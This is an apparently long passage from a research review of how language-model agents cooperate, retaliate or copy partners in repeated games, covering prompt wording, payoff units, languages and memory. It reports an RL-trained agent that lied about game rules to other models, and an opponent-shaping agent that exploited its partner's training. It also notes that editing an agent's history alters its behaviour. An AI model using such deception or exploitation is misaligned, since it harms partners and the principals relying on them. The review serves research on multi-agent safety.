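The first experiment used Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with 702 games for each model. In an analysis that also included human players from an earlier experiment, cooperation averaged 58.5% with partners of good reputation and 33.4% with partners of bad reputation. It averaged 54.6% when the partner's facial expressions were cooperative and 43.6% when they were competitive. The models may have used the expressions to infer intentions, since regret after a defection suggests that the partner didn't want that outcome. But the two sets of expressions also differed after mutual cooperation, so the models may just have cooperated more with a partner that smiled at the right moments.

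All three models responded to the partner's facial expressions, which signal intent, but the partner's moves affected their choices far more. On a standard measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, the partner's strategy scored 0.96 in Claude 3.5's games and its expression scored 0.01. The figures for GPT-4o were 0.72 and 0.03. For the human players they were 0.18 and 0.02, so people's choices depended much less on the partner's strategy.

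De Melo and colleagues then tested newer models that reason at length before answering, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. These models relied mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation, and responded to expressions only under some conditions. The researchers also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The newer models cooperated almost every time, while the older models had been much less consistent. If the scripted partners defected there as they did in the dilemma, the newer models' cooperation is strong evidence against blind copying, since a model that copied its partner would have defected in return and lost points.

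A model can defect after a hostile move without retaliating. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five smaller, downloadable models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four partner strategies, which included generous and extortionate ones. In some of its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B estimated the chance *p* that its partner would cooperate, then worked out that cooperating would earn 3*p* points and defecting 4*p* + 1. Since 4*p* + 1 is always larger, it defected. This reasoning leads to defection against any partner, friendly or hostile, but when the defection follows a hostile move, it looks like retaliation in the record.

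Jung and colleagues measured how much less each model cooperated after its partner exploited it than after mutual cooperation. A perfect mirror would score 1. This comparison is cleaner than the one between the two rates above because the model itself cooperated in both cases. The three reasoning models averaged 0.49. The two ordinary chat models averaged −0.07, and one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, cooperated more after its partner exploited it (−0.28). Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance. It leaves a principal open to exploitation, but a pair of such models wouldn't start a spiral.

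Reminding Qwen3-8B that the best move for one round may not give the highest total helped it distinguish generous partners from extortionate ones. The gap between its cooperation rates with the two grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. It cooperated more steadily with generous partners and continued to withdraw cooperation from extortionate ones. Jung and colleagues regard this as better reciprocity. It probably is for a principal facing an extortionist, since the model no longer abandons good partnerships. But the model's score for withdrawing cooperation after being exploited stayed high at about 0.9, close to a mirror's, so two copies could still find it hard to resume cooperation after an accidental defection.

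### What copies do to each other

In ordinary play, models don't seem to cooperate less when they face their own copies. Of the 16 models that played both copies and other models in *Large language models converge*, most cooperated with copies about as much as with others, or more. This fits what we would expect if a cooperative model gains from meeting another cooperative player, which would be true whether the models copied, reciprocated or had fixed dispositions.

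Changing the instructions given to some copies can change how the rest behave. Jung and colleagues had groups of five copies play ten-round matches with one another, and in some groups told two copies to keep cooperating even when a partner defected. The other three then cooperated more if they were reasoning models and less if they were chat models. The reasoning models' response is what theory predicts for agents that react to their partners, because a steady cooperator gives them cooperation to return and doesn't defect in response to their mistakes. Their response also suggests that the developer of many identical agents could vary the agents' instructions to make up for a shared weakness.

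A model might also behave differently if it knew that its partner was a copy, because it might expect them both to make the same choice. Pal and colleagues' prompt described the partner only as "another agent". If a model treats its own choice as evidence of its partner's, and thinks that their choices will match with probability *q*, cooperating in a single round earns 3*q* points on average and defecting earns 5 − 4*q*, so cooperating is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. But copies with different instructions often choose differently, as Qwen3 did under its two personas, and a partner could falsely claim to be a copy. Knowing that two agents run on the same model is therefore a weak basis for trust unless their instructions are also known.

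Most of these experiments can't separate copying from reciprocity, because they give the model no reason to think that a defection was an accident. The regretful faces come closest to giving it one. A more direct test would be to tell the model that a fault had reversed its partner's move and see whether the model still defected.

The risk of a spiral can be estimated without knowing the motive, because it depends on how often a model defects unprovoked and what both copies do next. Models differ widely on both. Copies of most of the commercial models in *Payoff scaling* look unlikely to get into long, visible exchanges of retaliation, and are more likely to settle into a shared pattern of defection. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's answers showed it defecting only after being exploited. Two copies that kept to those answers could cooperate for hundreds of rounds and then, if they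 moved simultaneously, begin taking turns defecting after a single mistaken defection.

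## Experiments in which one side sets the pattern

When two copies of a model play each other, each one's moves shape the other's, so it is hard to tell which is leading. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting one side's moves in advance. Those moves then don't depend on the model, so any link between the two sides' moves has to come from the model reacting to its partner.

Reaction strength (R) and self-persistence (P) predict how strong the link should be. As before, assume that the two influences add together. If a partner switches from always defecting to always cooperating, the model's cooperation rate eventually rises by

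R/(1 − P)

For a perfect mirror this is 1, so the partner decides everything. With the values from *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, it is 0.34 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.61 for Grok 4.20. Grok reacts less to any one move, but it also tends to repeat its own moves, so its partner's influence builds up. (Both figures may be too high, because the personas in those games can inflate P.)

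The remaining distance to the new level shrinks by the factor P every round, whichever way the partner switches, so under these assumptions a model recovers exactly as fast as it collapses. If real models recover more slowly than they collapse, something else must be slowing their recovery, such as a long memory.

### Partners that never change

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three older models play 100-round games against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. This setup makes a mirror easy to recognize, because it cooperates 70% of the time if its partner does.

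None of the models followed this straight line. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with every partner that ever defected, and almost always with one that never did. Llama 2 rarely cooperated unless its partner cooperated more than 40% of the time, and its cooperation rose most steeply when the partner's rate was between 60 and 70%. Both models responded strongly to the partner's behavior, but not in proportion to it.

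Against a partner that always defected, Llama 2 switched to defection within five to ten rounds. When its prompt contained the whole game instead of just the last ten rounds, it then gradually returned to cooperation, and from about round 50 it cooperated fully although its partner was still defecting. Neither mirroring nor reciprocity explains this return to cooperation. Fontana and colleagues suspect a general preference for positive words, combined with difficulty using long prompts.

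Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had different models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Three larger open models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) cooperated with one another in every round. The much smaller Llama-3-8B defected almost every time against a copy of itself, and every pairing that included it ended in mutual defection. The reported averages imply that neither model in these pairings cooperated in more than about three of the 50 rounds, so the larger model must have stopped cooperating almost immediately.

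Copying would produce this result, but so would self-protection or simple calculation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the larger models as choosing the best response, but we can't tell that from the moves alone.

Whatever the motive, the small model set the pattern because it reacted least. It kept defecting when the larger models cooperated, and they quickly became less cooperative. A model that keeps cooperating regardless of what its partners do might similarly make them more cooperative, as the steady cooperators did in Jung and colleagues' groups of reasoning models.

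These models are older, and the larger ones cooperated less consistently than the result suggests. They cooperated fully when asked for a move without any reasoning, and when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When they reasoned step by step, two copies of Llama-3-70B defected almost throughout, even without a hostile partner. Step-by-step reasoning also weakened the contrast between mixed pairs and pairs of large models.

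Models also don't always adapt when a partner is taking advantage of them. *When Agents Lie* (2026) studied groups of five agents that made public announcements over ten rounds. When the agents came from different providers, some earned more than others from the start, and the gaps did not close. The paper attributes this to differences in how the models interpreted the announcements. An agent that copied or repaid its partners' moves should have been able to narrow such a gap, at least in games like the prisoner's dilemma.

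### Partners trained to steer

A fixed partner influences a model only by accident, but developers can also train an agent to look for behavior that gets results. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it points. In one of the games, a negotiation called Trust-and-Split, each agent holds rock, paper or scissors, and the agent with the winning hand values the coins on the table more. Agents cooperate by being honest about their hands and letting the agent with the winning hand have the coins.

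The trained agent learned to lie about which hand beats which. In conversations reproduced in the paper, GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B both accepted the false claim and the division of coins that went with it. These examples show that the lie can work, but not how often. Mirroring does not explain why the models accepted, because an agent that mirrored its partner would have answered a greedy proposal with one of its own.

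The model in these conversations is influenced by what it has just read. In opponent shaping, one agent, the shaper, instead influences what its partner learns, by choosing moves so that the partner's later training pushes it toward behavior the shaper wants. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested this with two copies of a small model, gemma-2-2b-it.

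The partner was an ordinary learner. In each round of a 20-round game, it saw the previous round, and after the game it adjusted its weights to earn more in the next game. The shaper played five such games in a row before adjusting its weights, and trained on its total score across the five. It also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. It could therefore learn that accepting a lower score in one game raised its score later, after the partner had adjusted. The researchers compared the results with those of two ordinary learners.

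| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

*(Average points per round after training.)*

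In chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and both do badly if neither swerves. The shaper learned to go straight, and its partner learned to swerve. In the Stag Hunt, two ordinary learners settled on the safe but poorer option in 90% of runs, whereas the shaper consistently led both players to the better one. In the last row, Garcia Segura and colleagues had changed only the shaper's payoffs. Its partner still had the usual temptation to defect but learned to cooperate. Whether the method exploited or helped the partner therefore depended on what the shaper had to gain.

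The result in the first row is the most worrying. Early in training, both agents cooperated often. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and then gradually reduced it further. By the end, the partner was cooperating almost every time with an agent that almost always defected, which is the opposite of mirroring. Over a 20-round game, the shaper finished about 77 points ahead. A partner that kept to tit-for-tat could never have fallen behind by more than one round's gap, about 4 points with these payoffs.

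Copying therefore protects an agent only while it keeps copying, and a partner that can influence the agent's training may be able to remove the habit altogether. The shaper did equally well against partners that began by cooperating about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the time, so starting out less cooperative did not protect a partner.

When a model's weights stay fixed, a partner's influence ends with the conversation, unless the model keeps notes. If training changes the weights, the change remains in later interactions with other partners, although the researchers did not test the exploited agent with new partners. Opponent shaping is therefore mainly a danger for agents that developers keep training on records of their own interactions. The experiment also used one small model that answered with a single symbol and trained for 200 to 300 cycles, so it is uncertain how well the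 method would work on a large model that negotiates in sentences.

### Partners that change course

Singh measured how many rounds players needed to adapt when a scripted partner switched strategies partway through a game. The best-performing model took 3.7 rounds on average, compared with 5.4 for ten human volunteers.

The comparison with people is weak. Ten is a small sample, and the paper says in some places that models adapt faster than people and in others that they adapt more slowly, although its averages show the models adapting faster. It also reports an adaptation time of 2.1 rounds for games in which the partner never switched, so some of the 3.7 rounds may be the time a model needs to settle down.

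When the partner switched from cooperative to hostile, the models' cooperation dropped by around 20% and then slowly rose again. An agent that mirrored its partner would have stopped cooperating altogether, because the partner only defected after the switch. The later rise wasn't a reconciliation either, since the partner was still defecting. Singh also tested the switch from hostile to cooperative but doesn't report the 3.7-round figure separately for each direction, so it can't be used to compare collapse with recovery.

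*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes a test that changes the partner's behavior in both directions. Each player chose an amount, and a larger amount increased that player's profit at the other's expense, up to a point. In round 6, the experimenters forced the partner to raise its amount to 5.625, and the agent responded with 5.0. In round 7, they forced the partner to lower its amount to 2.5, and the agent responded with 3.75, which the paper describes as restored cooperation.

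An agent that mirrored its partner would have chosen 5.625 and then 2.5. By the paper's profit formula, an agent maximizing only that round's profit would have chosen about 4.7 and then 6.25. The agent in the demonstration answered hostility with somewhat less hostility, and a generous concession with ordinary cooperation. That looks more like reciprocity than copying, and such an agent would dampen an escalating conflict. The agent also returned to cooperation as quickly as it had retaliated. But this was a single demonstration with one hostile move followed immediately by a conciliatory one, so it provides little evidence about long conflicts.

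### How quickly a model comes back

The answers Pal and colleagues collected allow a rough comparison of how cooperation collapses and recovers. All five models usually retaliated straight after a first defection. If both sides had been defecting and the partner started to cooperate for good, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 would cooperate in that same round, one round sooner than a mirror. Llama would nearly always cooperate within two rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have a 42% chance of cooperating in the first round, but if it didn't, it would take another 50 rounds on average. GPT-4o would never resume cooperating.

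Models therefore differ much more in how fast they recover than in how fast they collapse. But the questions covered only a single previous round, and a model in a real dispute may have dozens of hostile rounds in its prompt.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a longer record by letting copies of seven open models play for up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 past rounds visible. More memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The effect was mildest in the prisoner's dilemma, where five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round as long as they could see at least one past round. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, whose cooperation fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with 80.

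A long memory would delay recovery. Suppose an agent remembers the last 80 rounds and cooperates in proportion to how often its partner cooperated in them. If the partner defects ten times after a long friendly history, the agent's cooperation falls to 87.5%. It stays there for 70 rounds after the partner resumes cooperating, because only old friendly rounds are dropping out of its memory, and then takes ten more to return to 100%. An agent that remembers two rounds falls to zero but recovers fully two rounds after the defections end. Both agents lose ten rounds' worth of cooperation in total. Since the real models lost more with longer memories, they probably weighted past defections more than proportionally, or copies provoked each other into further defections.

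Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the record was responsible by rewriting it. In a game about trusting a partner to return a favor, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. All five models they tested then cooperated substantially more, and the effect shrank as more real rounds were kept. The prompt still showed 80 rounds, so its length can't explain the change. Seeding can therefore work even when the friendly behavior never took place, and anyone able to edit an agent's record of past dealings could change how it treats its partner.

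Actual cooperation from the partner was less effective. When the researchers paired a copy of a model that saw two rounds of history with one that saw 80, the short-memory copy kept cooperating more often than its partner did. For Llama-4-Scout-17B, the gap was 28 percentage points. If continued cooperation were enough to make a model cooperate again quickly, the gap should have closed.

A later experiment by several of the same researchers comes closest to the test needed to settle the matter. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave models invented histories and asked for one decision. In one history, nobody cooperated for 20 rounds and then everybody did. In another, everybody cooperated for 20 rounds and then the model's partners stopped. Comparing the two would show whether a model is quicker to give up on partners than to forgive them, but the main results average over these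 and five other patterns.

The experiment does show that models respond to past play even in what they are told is the last round. In the game, each player decides whether to contribute to a shared pool. Seeing the record of an earlier game lowered contributions by 16 to 22 percentage points when models were told that another round was likely, and by 12 to 16 points when they were told that this was the last. A model planning only for later gains would have ignored the record in a last round. Either copying or sincere reciprocity could explain the effect, which varied a great deal between model families.

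Liu and colleagues also compared versions of the same models from different stages of training. Increasing the visible history from two rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in models trained only to predict text, 8 points after training on example answers, and 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards. So the later training seems to make models more sensitive to a long record. These results give little support to the suspicion that text prediction alone makes models repeat old hostility.

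People have similar difficulty returning to cooperation. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) found that when people in 134 Honduran villages played games about contributing to a shared pool, they moved from low to high cooperation less often than from high to low. Villages were likely to end up cooperating if about 60% of players contributed generously in the first round.

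A cooperative partner can restore cooperation in at least some models after brief hostility, through the same responsiveness that lets a hostile partner undermine it. But no experiment has shown that models recover from a long hostile spell as quickly as they collapse, and the evidence on memory suggests that recovery is often slower. Slower recovery favors the hostile partner, because a partner trying to restore cooperation keeps losing points while it waits. It gives up only 1 point with a mirror, but 50 points with a model that takes 50 rounds to respond, and it then needs another 25 rounds of mutual cooperation to earn them back. A partner that can't tell how long the model will take has little reason to keep trying.

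## Experiments that rename the moves or rescale the stakes

Researchers can rename the moves and rescale the payoffs in the games described so far without changing the games. An agent that responded only to the payoffs would play as before, but many models play differently. The phrase "collapses under relabeling" covers two different problems with their cooperation, and only one is specific to copying.

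### Shared names and crossed names

Suppose an experiment renames "cooperate" to "Circle" and "defect" to "Square" for both players. A perfect mirror copies Circle as faithfully as it copied "cooperate", so the new names can affect only its opening move, when it has nothing to copy. But two mirrors keep whatever pattern they start with. If each has a 70% chance of opening cooperatively, and neither makes an error, 49% of pairs will cooperate throughout, 42% will take turns defecting, and 9% will always defect.

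Two reciprocators can also get stuck harming each other if both open with a harmful move. But reciprocating requires information about what each move is worth, and an agent needs that same information to open well.

Crossed names, as in the earlier example with L and R, cause a different problem. L is cooperative for agent A but hostile for agent B, and R is the reverse. Both agents open cooperatively, then copy the name of the other's last move.

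| Round | A plays | B plays | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L (cooperates) | R (cooperates) | 3, 3 |
| 2 | R (defects) | L (defects) | 1, 1 |
| 3 | L (cooperates) | R (cooperates) | 3, 3 |
| 4 | R (defects) | L (defects) | 1, 1 |

The agents average 2 points a round instead of 3, although both started by cooperating and neither made a mistake. If B opens with L instead, both agents stay on L and B exploits A in every round. After 100 rounds A is 500 points behind, whereas a mirror in the ordinary game is never more than 5 behind.

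An error can also start this kind of exploitation. If each agent errs on 1% of its moves, a run of one-sided exploitation lasts about 50 rounds on average and leaves the exploited agent about 250 points behind. Over a very long game the two agents do equally badly, averaging 2.25 points each per round, but a long run may put the exploited agent's principal out of business before the losses even out.

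A partner that understands the situation can exploit a name-copier on purpose. B only has to keep playing L, because A copies the name and so plays the move that happens to benefit B. If A were an ordinary mirror, B would have to cooperate to win back A's cooperation.

Crossed names, where the same word describes a helpful move by one party and a harmful move by the other, are probably common outside the laboratory. For example, a client that agrees to delay a deadline helps its contractor, but a contractor that delays its work harms the client. If the contractor's agent mirrored the client's delay, it would harm a client that had just helped it.

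### Removing the familiar words one step at a time

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested how much their models' cooperation depended on the prompt's wording. They started with a prompt that named the prisoner's dilemma and stated that mutual defection was its equilibrium, the outcome from which neither player gains by switching alone. They then changed the prompt in steps and had two copies of each model play 50 rounds, answering without reasoning. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

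| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Game not named, payoffs changed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The payoff change doubled every number and added 1, which leaves the incentives unchanged. The three larger models cooperated at or near 100% through all of these changes as long as the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" remained. When those words were removed, their cooperation fell to roughly 50%.

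The small model reacted to a different part of the wording, the name of the game. It almost always defected when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated about half the time when the prompt called the same payoffs a "decision task". A famous name can therefore reduce a model's cooperation as well as increase it.

Renaming the moves made the models' play unreliable more than hostile. When the researchers had the models always choose their most probable answer, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round even when the moves were called Circle and Square, while Qwen2.5-32B cooperated in 8% of rounds. The figures cover whole games, so we can't tell from them whether the models stopped opening with cooperation or reacted differently later on.

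*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) examined only the opening move. The study used a prisoner's dilemma with prison sentences as payoffs and swapped the consequences of the two moves, so that two players who both chose "defect" served one year each and two who both chose "cooperate" served three. A model that followed the payoffs would now open with "defect". The table shows how often the models did so, or chose the equivalent letter when the moves were called X and Y.

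| Prompt with swapped payoffs | GPT-4o, reasoning first | GPT-4o, answering directly | Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | Mistral-Nemo, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Doesn't name it, keeps "cooperate" and "defect" | 35% | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| Calls the moves X and Y | 100% | 70% | 75% | 90% |

When the prompt named the game, both models opened with the word "cooperate" every time, although it was now the harmful choice. Two mirroring agents that opened this way would keep choosing "cooperate" and serve three years each per round instead of one. Reasoning did not reliably help. With the familiar words, GPT-4o was less likely to follow the payoffs if it reasoned first, and Ong found that it had recognized the game and misremembered part of the payoff table. When the moves were labeled X and Y, reasoning made it follow the payoffs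 every time.

When the moves were named X and Y, the models opened in at least 70% of runs with the move that was cooperative under the payoffs, whether or not the payoffs had been swapped. So neutral names don't necessarily stop models from opening cooperatively, and can even correct a mistaken opening. Each figure comes from about 20 runs of models that are now old, so this is better evidence that the problem can occur than that current models have it.

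### Six dilemmas that no model had seen

A model may recognize the standard payoffs even when the moves have new names, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs and moves named Circle and Square. Six were social dilemmas with the same basic conflict as the prisoner's dilemma. The three larger models, which had always cooperated in the named game, cooperated between 0 and 39% of the time in these six. Llama-3-8B cooperated 95% of the time in one of them, 31% in another, and almost never in the rest.

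The names can't account for the whole difference, because players also had less reason to cooperate in four of the six games. In those games, mutual cooperation gave at least one player only 1 point more than mutual defection, compared with 2 points more for each player in the standard game. Changing only the names, from "Cooperate" and "Defect" to Circle and Square, is a cleaner test of their effect.

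The random games also provide an accidental test of name-copying. In four of the six, according to the listed payoffs, Circle was the cooperative move for one player and Square for the other. If two name-copiers both start by defecting in such a game, they choose different shapes, then swap shapes every round and so cooperate half the time. The larger models cooperated in 0 to 25% of rounds in these four games, and the small model in 0 to 2%. In two of these games, the small model's reported averages imply that both copies of the model defected in at least four rounds out of five. Each copy must therefore have kept the same shape for most of the game, whereas name-copiers would have swapped.

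Another of the crossed games was a partial exception. In it, the two copies of Llama-3-8B chose the same shape in at least two-thirds of rounds on average, so one was exploiting the other much of the time. Name-copying would produce this result, but so would a shared preference for one of the shapes, and the three runs varied widely. Overall, these four games provide little sign of blind copying of names, at least in models that answer without reasoning. They do show that models that cooperate in a familiar game can defect in an unfamiliar one.

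### What happens inside the model

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into probabilities for the next word. A method called the logit lens applies the same conversion to the output of any earlier layer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used it at the point where the model was about to answer.

The first three-quarters of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers favored "Defect". The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% by the second-to-last layer and fell to 39% in the last. In both Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, it peaked at 97%, then ended at 82% in the Llama model and 59% in the Qwen model. When the moves were renamed Circle and Square for Llama-3-8B, the late rise disappeared, and the probability of the cooperative choice ended at 15%.

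This supports the idea that the words themselves trigger cooperation. The late rise was even stronger in a version of Llama-3-8B trained only to predict text, and the last layer of that version didn't reverse it. So the friendly associations of "cooperate" seem to come from ordinary writing, and later training seems to weaken them in this model. But that comparison used an earlier, less controlled set of prompts.

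The internal readings are a poor guide to what a model does after reasoning. Llama-3-70B had the highest final probability of cooperating, at 82%, yet two copies of it defected almost throughout when they reasoned first. These results contradict the paper's own argument that the final probabilities match how the models play when they reason step by step.

One of the internal findings looks like copying, but it does not show what the model was copying. Each prompt contained a record of earlier rounds in which the players had repeated their moves. With neutral names, the small model gave the repeated move a probability of 85 to 93%. With "Cooperate" and "Defect", it still gave "Cooperate" about 37% after a record of only defections. In the renamed prisoner's dilemma, both players had made the same move in every earlier round, so the model may have been copying its partner, repeating itself,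 or continuing with the most frequent word. Its play in the games with crossed names makes copying the partner the least likely of these.

Whichever explanation is right, the familiar words seem to weaken the influence of the record. A developer who tested this model with "Cooperate" and "Defect" would underestimate how firmly it sticks to an established pattern, including a hostile one, when the moves have other names.

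### Models that cooperate without the words

In other experiments, some models cooperated even when the moves had neutral names. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, all 25 models saw moves with randomly assigned neutral names such as "Option J" and "Option F". Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99 to 100% of opening rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in 87%, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. Over whole games, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5%. Pal and colleagues also used neutral letters, and their five models cooperated fully when the game was long enough.

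A neutral prompt is a sensible precaution, and newer experiments still use one. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the moves Blue and Yellow. But measuring how much the names matter requires testing the same model with both neutral and non-neutral names. Claude Opus 4.6 might open cooperatively whatever the moves are called, but these results don't establish that.

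A good result also doesn't necessarily carry over to a developer's next model. In the same 25-model comparison, cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Both changes are about as large as the effect of renaming the moves in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos' experiment.

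The best evidence of consistency comes from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which reports that some modern models behaved consistently across different cooperation problems, payoffs and prompt framings. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, every model tested except GPT-4o defected essentially every time when given no further information. When each model was given a score for how similar its partner was to it, six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%. With the usual payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the chance of matching choices is above 71%, so switching in that range is at least reasonable.

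Other models in the same experiments were easier to sway. Some cooperated much less when the score described the agents' differences instead of their similarities, although 30% different means the same as 70% alike. Gemini, Grok and one of the Qwen models cooperated even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. The games had one round, so there was no earlier move to copy. The consistency of the better models therefore shows that they can respond to the substance of a choice, but not how they would handle a hostile partner.

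### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number is an even stricter test, because theory predicts that this should have exactly zero effect on a player that cares only about the payoffs. Each player still prefers the same outcomes by the same proportions, just as a price means the same in dollars as in cents.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested three payoff scales and two languages in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* and found that cooperation changed. Several of them then ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They multiplied the games' penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 by each of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. The moves already had neutral names, Option A and Option B, so any effect of scaling was in addition to the effect of those names. The last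 column of the table shows how much first-round cooperation varied across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest cooperation (at factor) | Highest cooperation (at factor) | Variation in opening round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% (0.25) | 45% (1) | 18 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% (0.01) | 68% (5) | 31 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% (1,000) | 87% (0.25) | 37 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% (100) | 49% (0.1) | 5 points |
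| Grok 4.20 | 27% (0.01) | 91% (2) | 76 points |

All five models departed from the prediction by a statistically significant amount, but in different directions. As the factor rose from 0.01 to 1, Grok's cooperation rose by 53 percentage points and GPT-5.4 Nano's by 14, while Qwen3's fell by 6. Averaging the models would hide much of the problem, because the five-model average varied by only 15 points, less than a quarter of the variation in Grok alone.

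Higher stakes don't consistently bring more cooperation either. Grok cooperated 81% of the time at the original payoffs, 65% when they were 100 times larger, and 87% when they were 1,000 times larger. An agent would see numbers 100 times larger if an invoice changed from dollars to cents.

Neither copying nor retaliation can explain the variation in the opening round, because each player has seen only its instructions and the payoffs at that point. If the agents copied each other from then on, a difference caused by the payoff units alone could last the whole game.

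The effect of telling models to be cooperative also depended on the units. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. The difference was 22 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 46 for Gemini. At the larger scales, these two models cooperated more under the cooperative instruction, by 21 and 22 points respectively. A principal that relied on such an instruction might get the opposite of what it wanted because the amounts were written as small fractions.

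The researchers don't know why this happens. To test whether number formatting might explain it, they showed Gemini three decimal places instead of two. That changed its cooperation by about 1 percentage point, while increasing the payoffs tenfold in the same format changed it by almost 10. The rest of the prompt, which tells a story about a criminal interrogation, may also have more influence when the numbers look small. Chance is an unlikely explanation, at least for Gemini, because repeating its games at four scales gave results within 4 points of the originals.

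The ladder experiment by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos seems to conflict with this, since new payoffs barely affected the larger models. But their experiment changed the numbers much less and kept the moves' familiar names. Models may rely on those names when they are present and on how the numbers look when they aren't. Testing this would require changing both the names and the numbers in experiments on the same models.

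### The same game in different languages

Translating the prompt shouldn't change a player's incentives either. *Payoff scaling* compared five languages, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts told the models to maximize a reward while describing the payoffs as penalties, so the results in those languages could reflect this contradiction. The English, French and Vietnamese prompts are easier to compare. At the original payoffs, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 86% of the time in English, 55% in French and 50% in Vietnamese. Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated most in English (44%) and least in Vietnamese (26%), whereas Gemini showed the reverse (74% in English and 81% in Vietnamese).

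Language also affected how strongly the models reacted to the units. Across the ten scales, Grok's cooperation ranged from 14% to 100% in English but never fell below 46% in French. Four of the five models were most sensitive to the units in English, which is worrying because developers do much of their testing in English with whichever units are convenient. But Qwen3's cooperation varied by no more than about 16 percentage points across the scales in any of the languages.

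Both players in a game read the same language, so these results don't show what happens when one company's agent works in English and the other's in Vietnamese. Each agent's prompt might influence its first move, and if both agents then copied each other, they would keep the same combination of moves.

### What a developer should test

A good score on a named game is weak evidence about how an agent will behave in a contract, a market or a dispute between network operators, because a real dispute may have no move called "cooperate". If one network operator limits another's traffic, or a supplier withholds a shipment, the agent has to work out whether that is an attack, a precaution or a fault.

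A bad score is equally hard to generalize. Llama-3-8B looked hostile until the prompt stopped naming the game, and Grok looked hostile until the stakes were larger. Based on such a score, an operator might reject a model that would have cooperated in the operator's business.

A better test would use the names, units and language of the intended job and vary them one at a time. It should also record the opening move separately from later replies, because a model that opens badly needs a different correction from one that retaliates too readily.

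Unlike ordinary games, games with crossed names make copying and reciprocity predict opposite moves. If L is cooperative for the agent and hostile for its partner, the researcher can script the partner to play L in every round. An agent that copies names will also play L and keep being exploited, while one that responds to the effect of the partner's move will switch to R. The random games had crossed names by accident, but both sides chose freely, which makes the results harder to interpret. A scripted version would test for the kind of mirroring that is easiest to exploit, though it would not show whether the agent considers its partner's intentions.

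Testing this thoroughly is cheap. *Payoff scaling* collected 12,000 ten-round games from six models for less than $160, including pilot and failed runs.

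## Simulated markets, negotiations and crises

A game with two moves can't show whether an agent answers a lie with a threat, or a threat with a worse threat. Researchers have therefore placed language models in simulated businesses, debates, traffic disputes and nuclear crises, where the agents write to each other and can do varying amounts of harm. Runaway escalation is possible in these settings if each full exchange leaves hostility higher than before.

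### Misaligned emails between rival businesses

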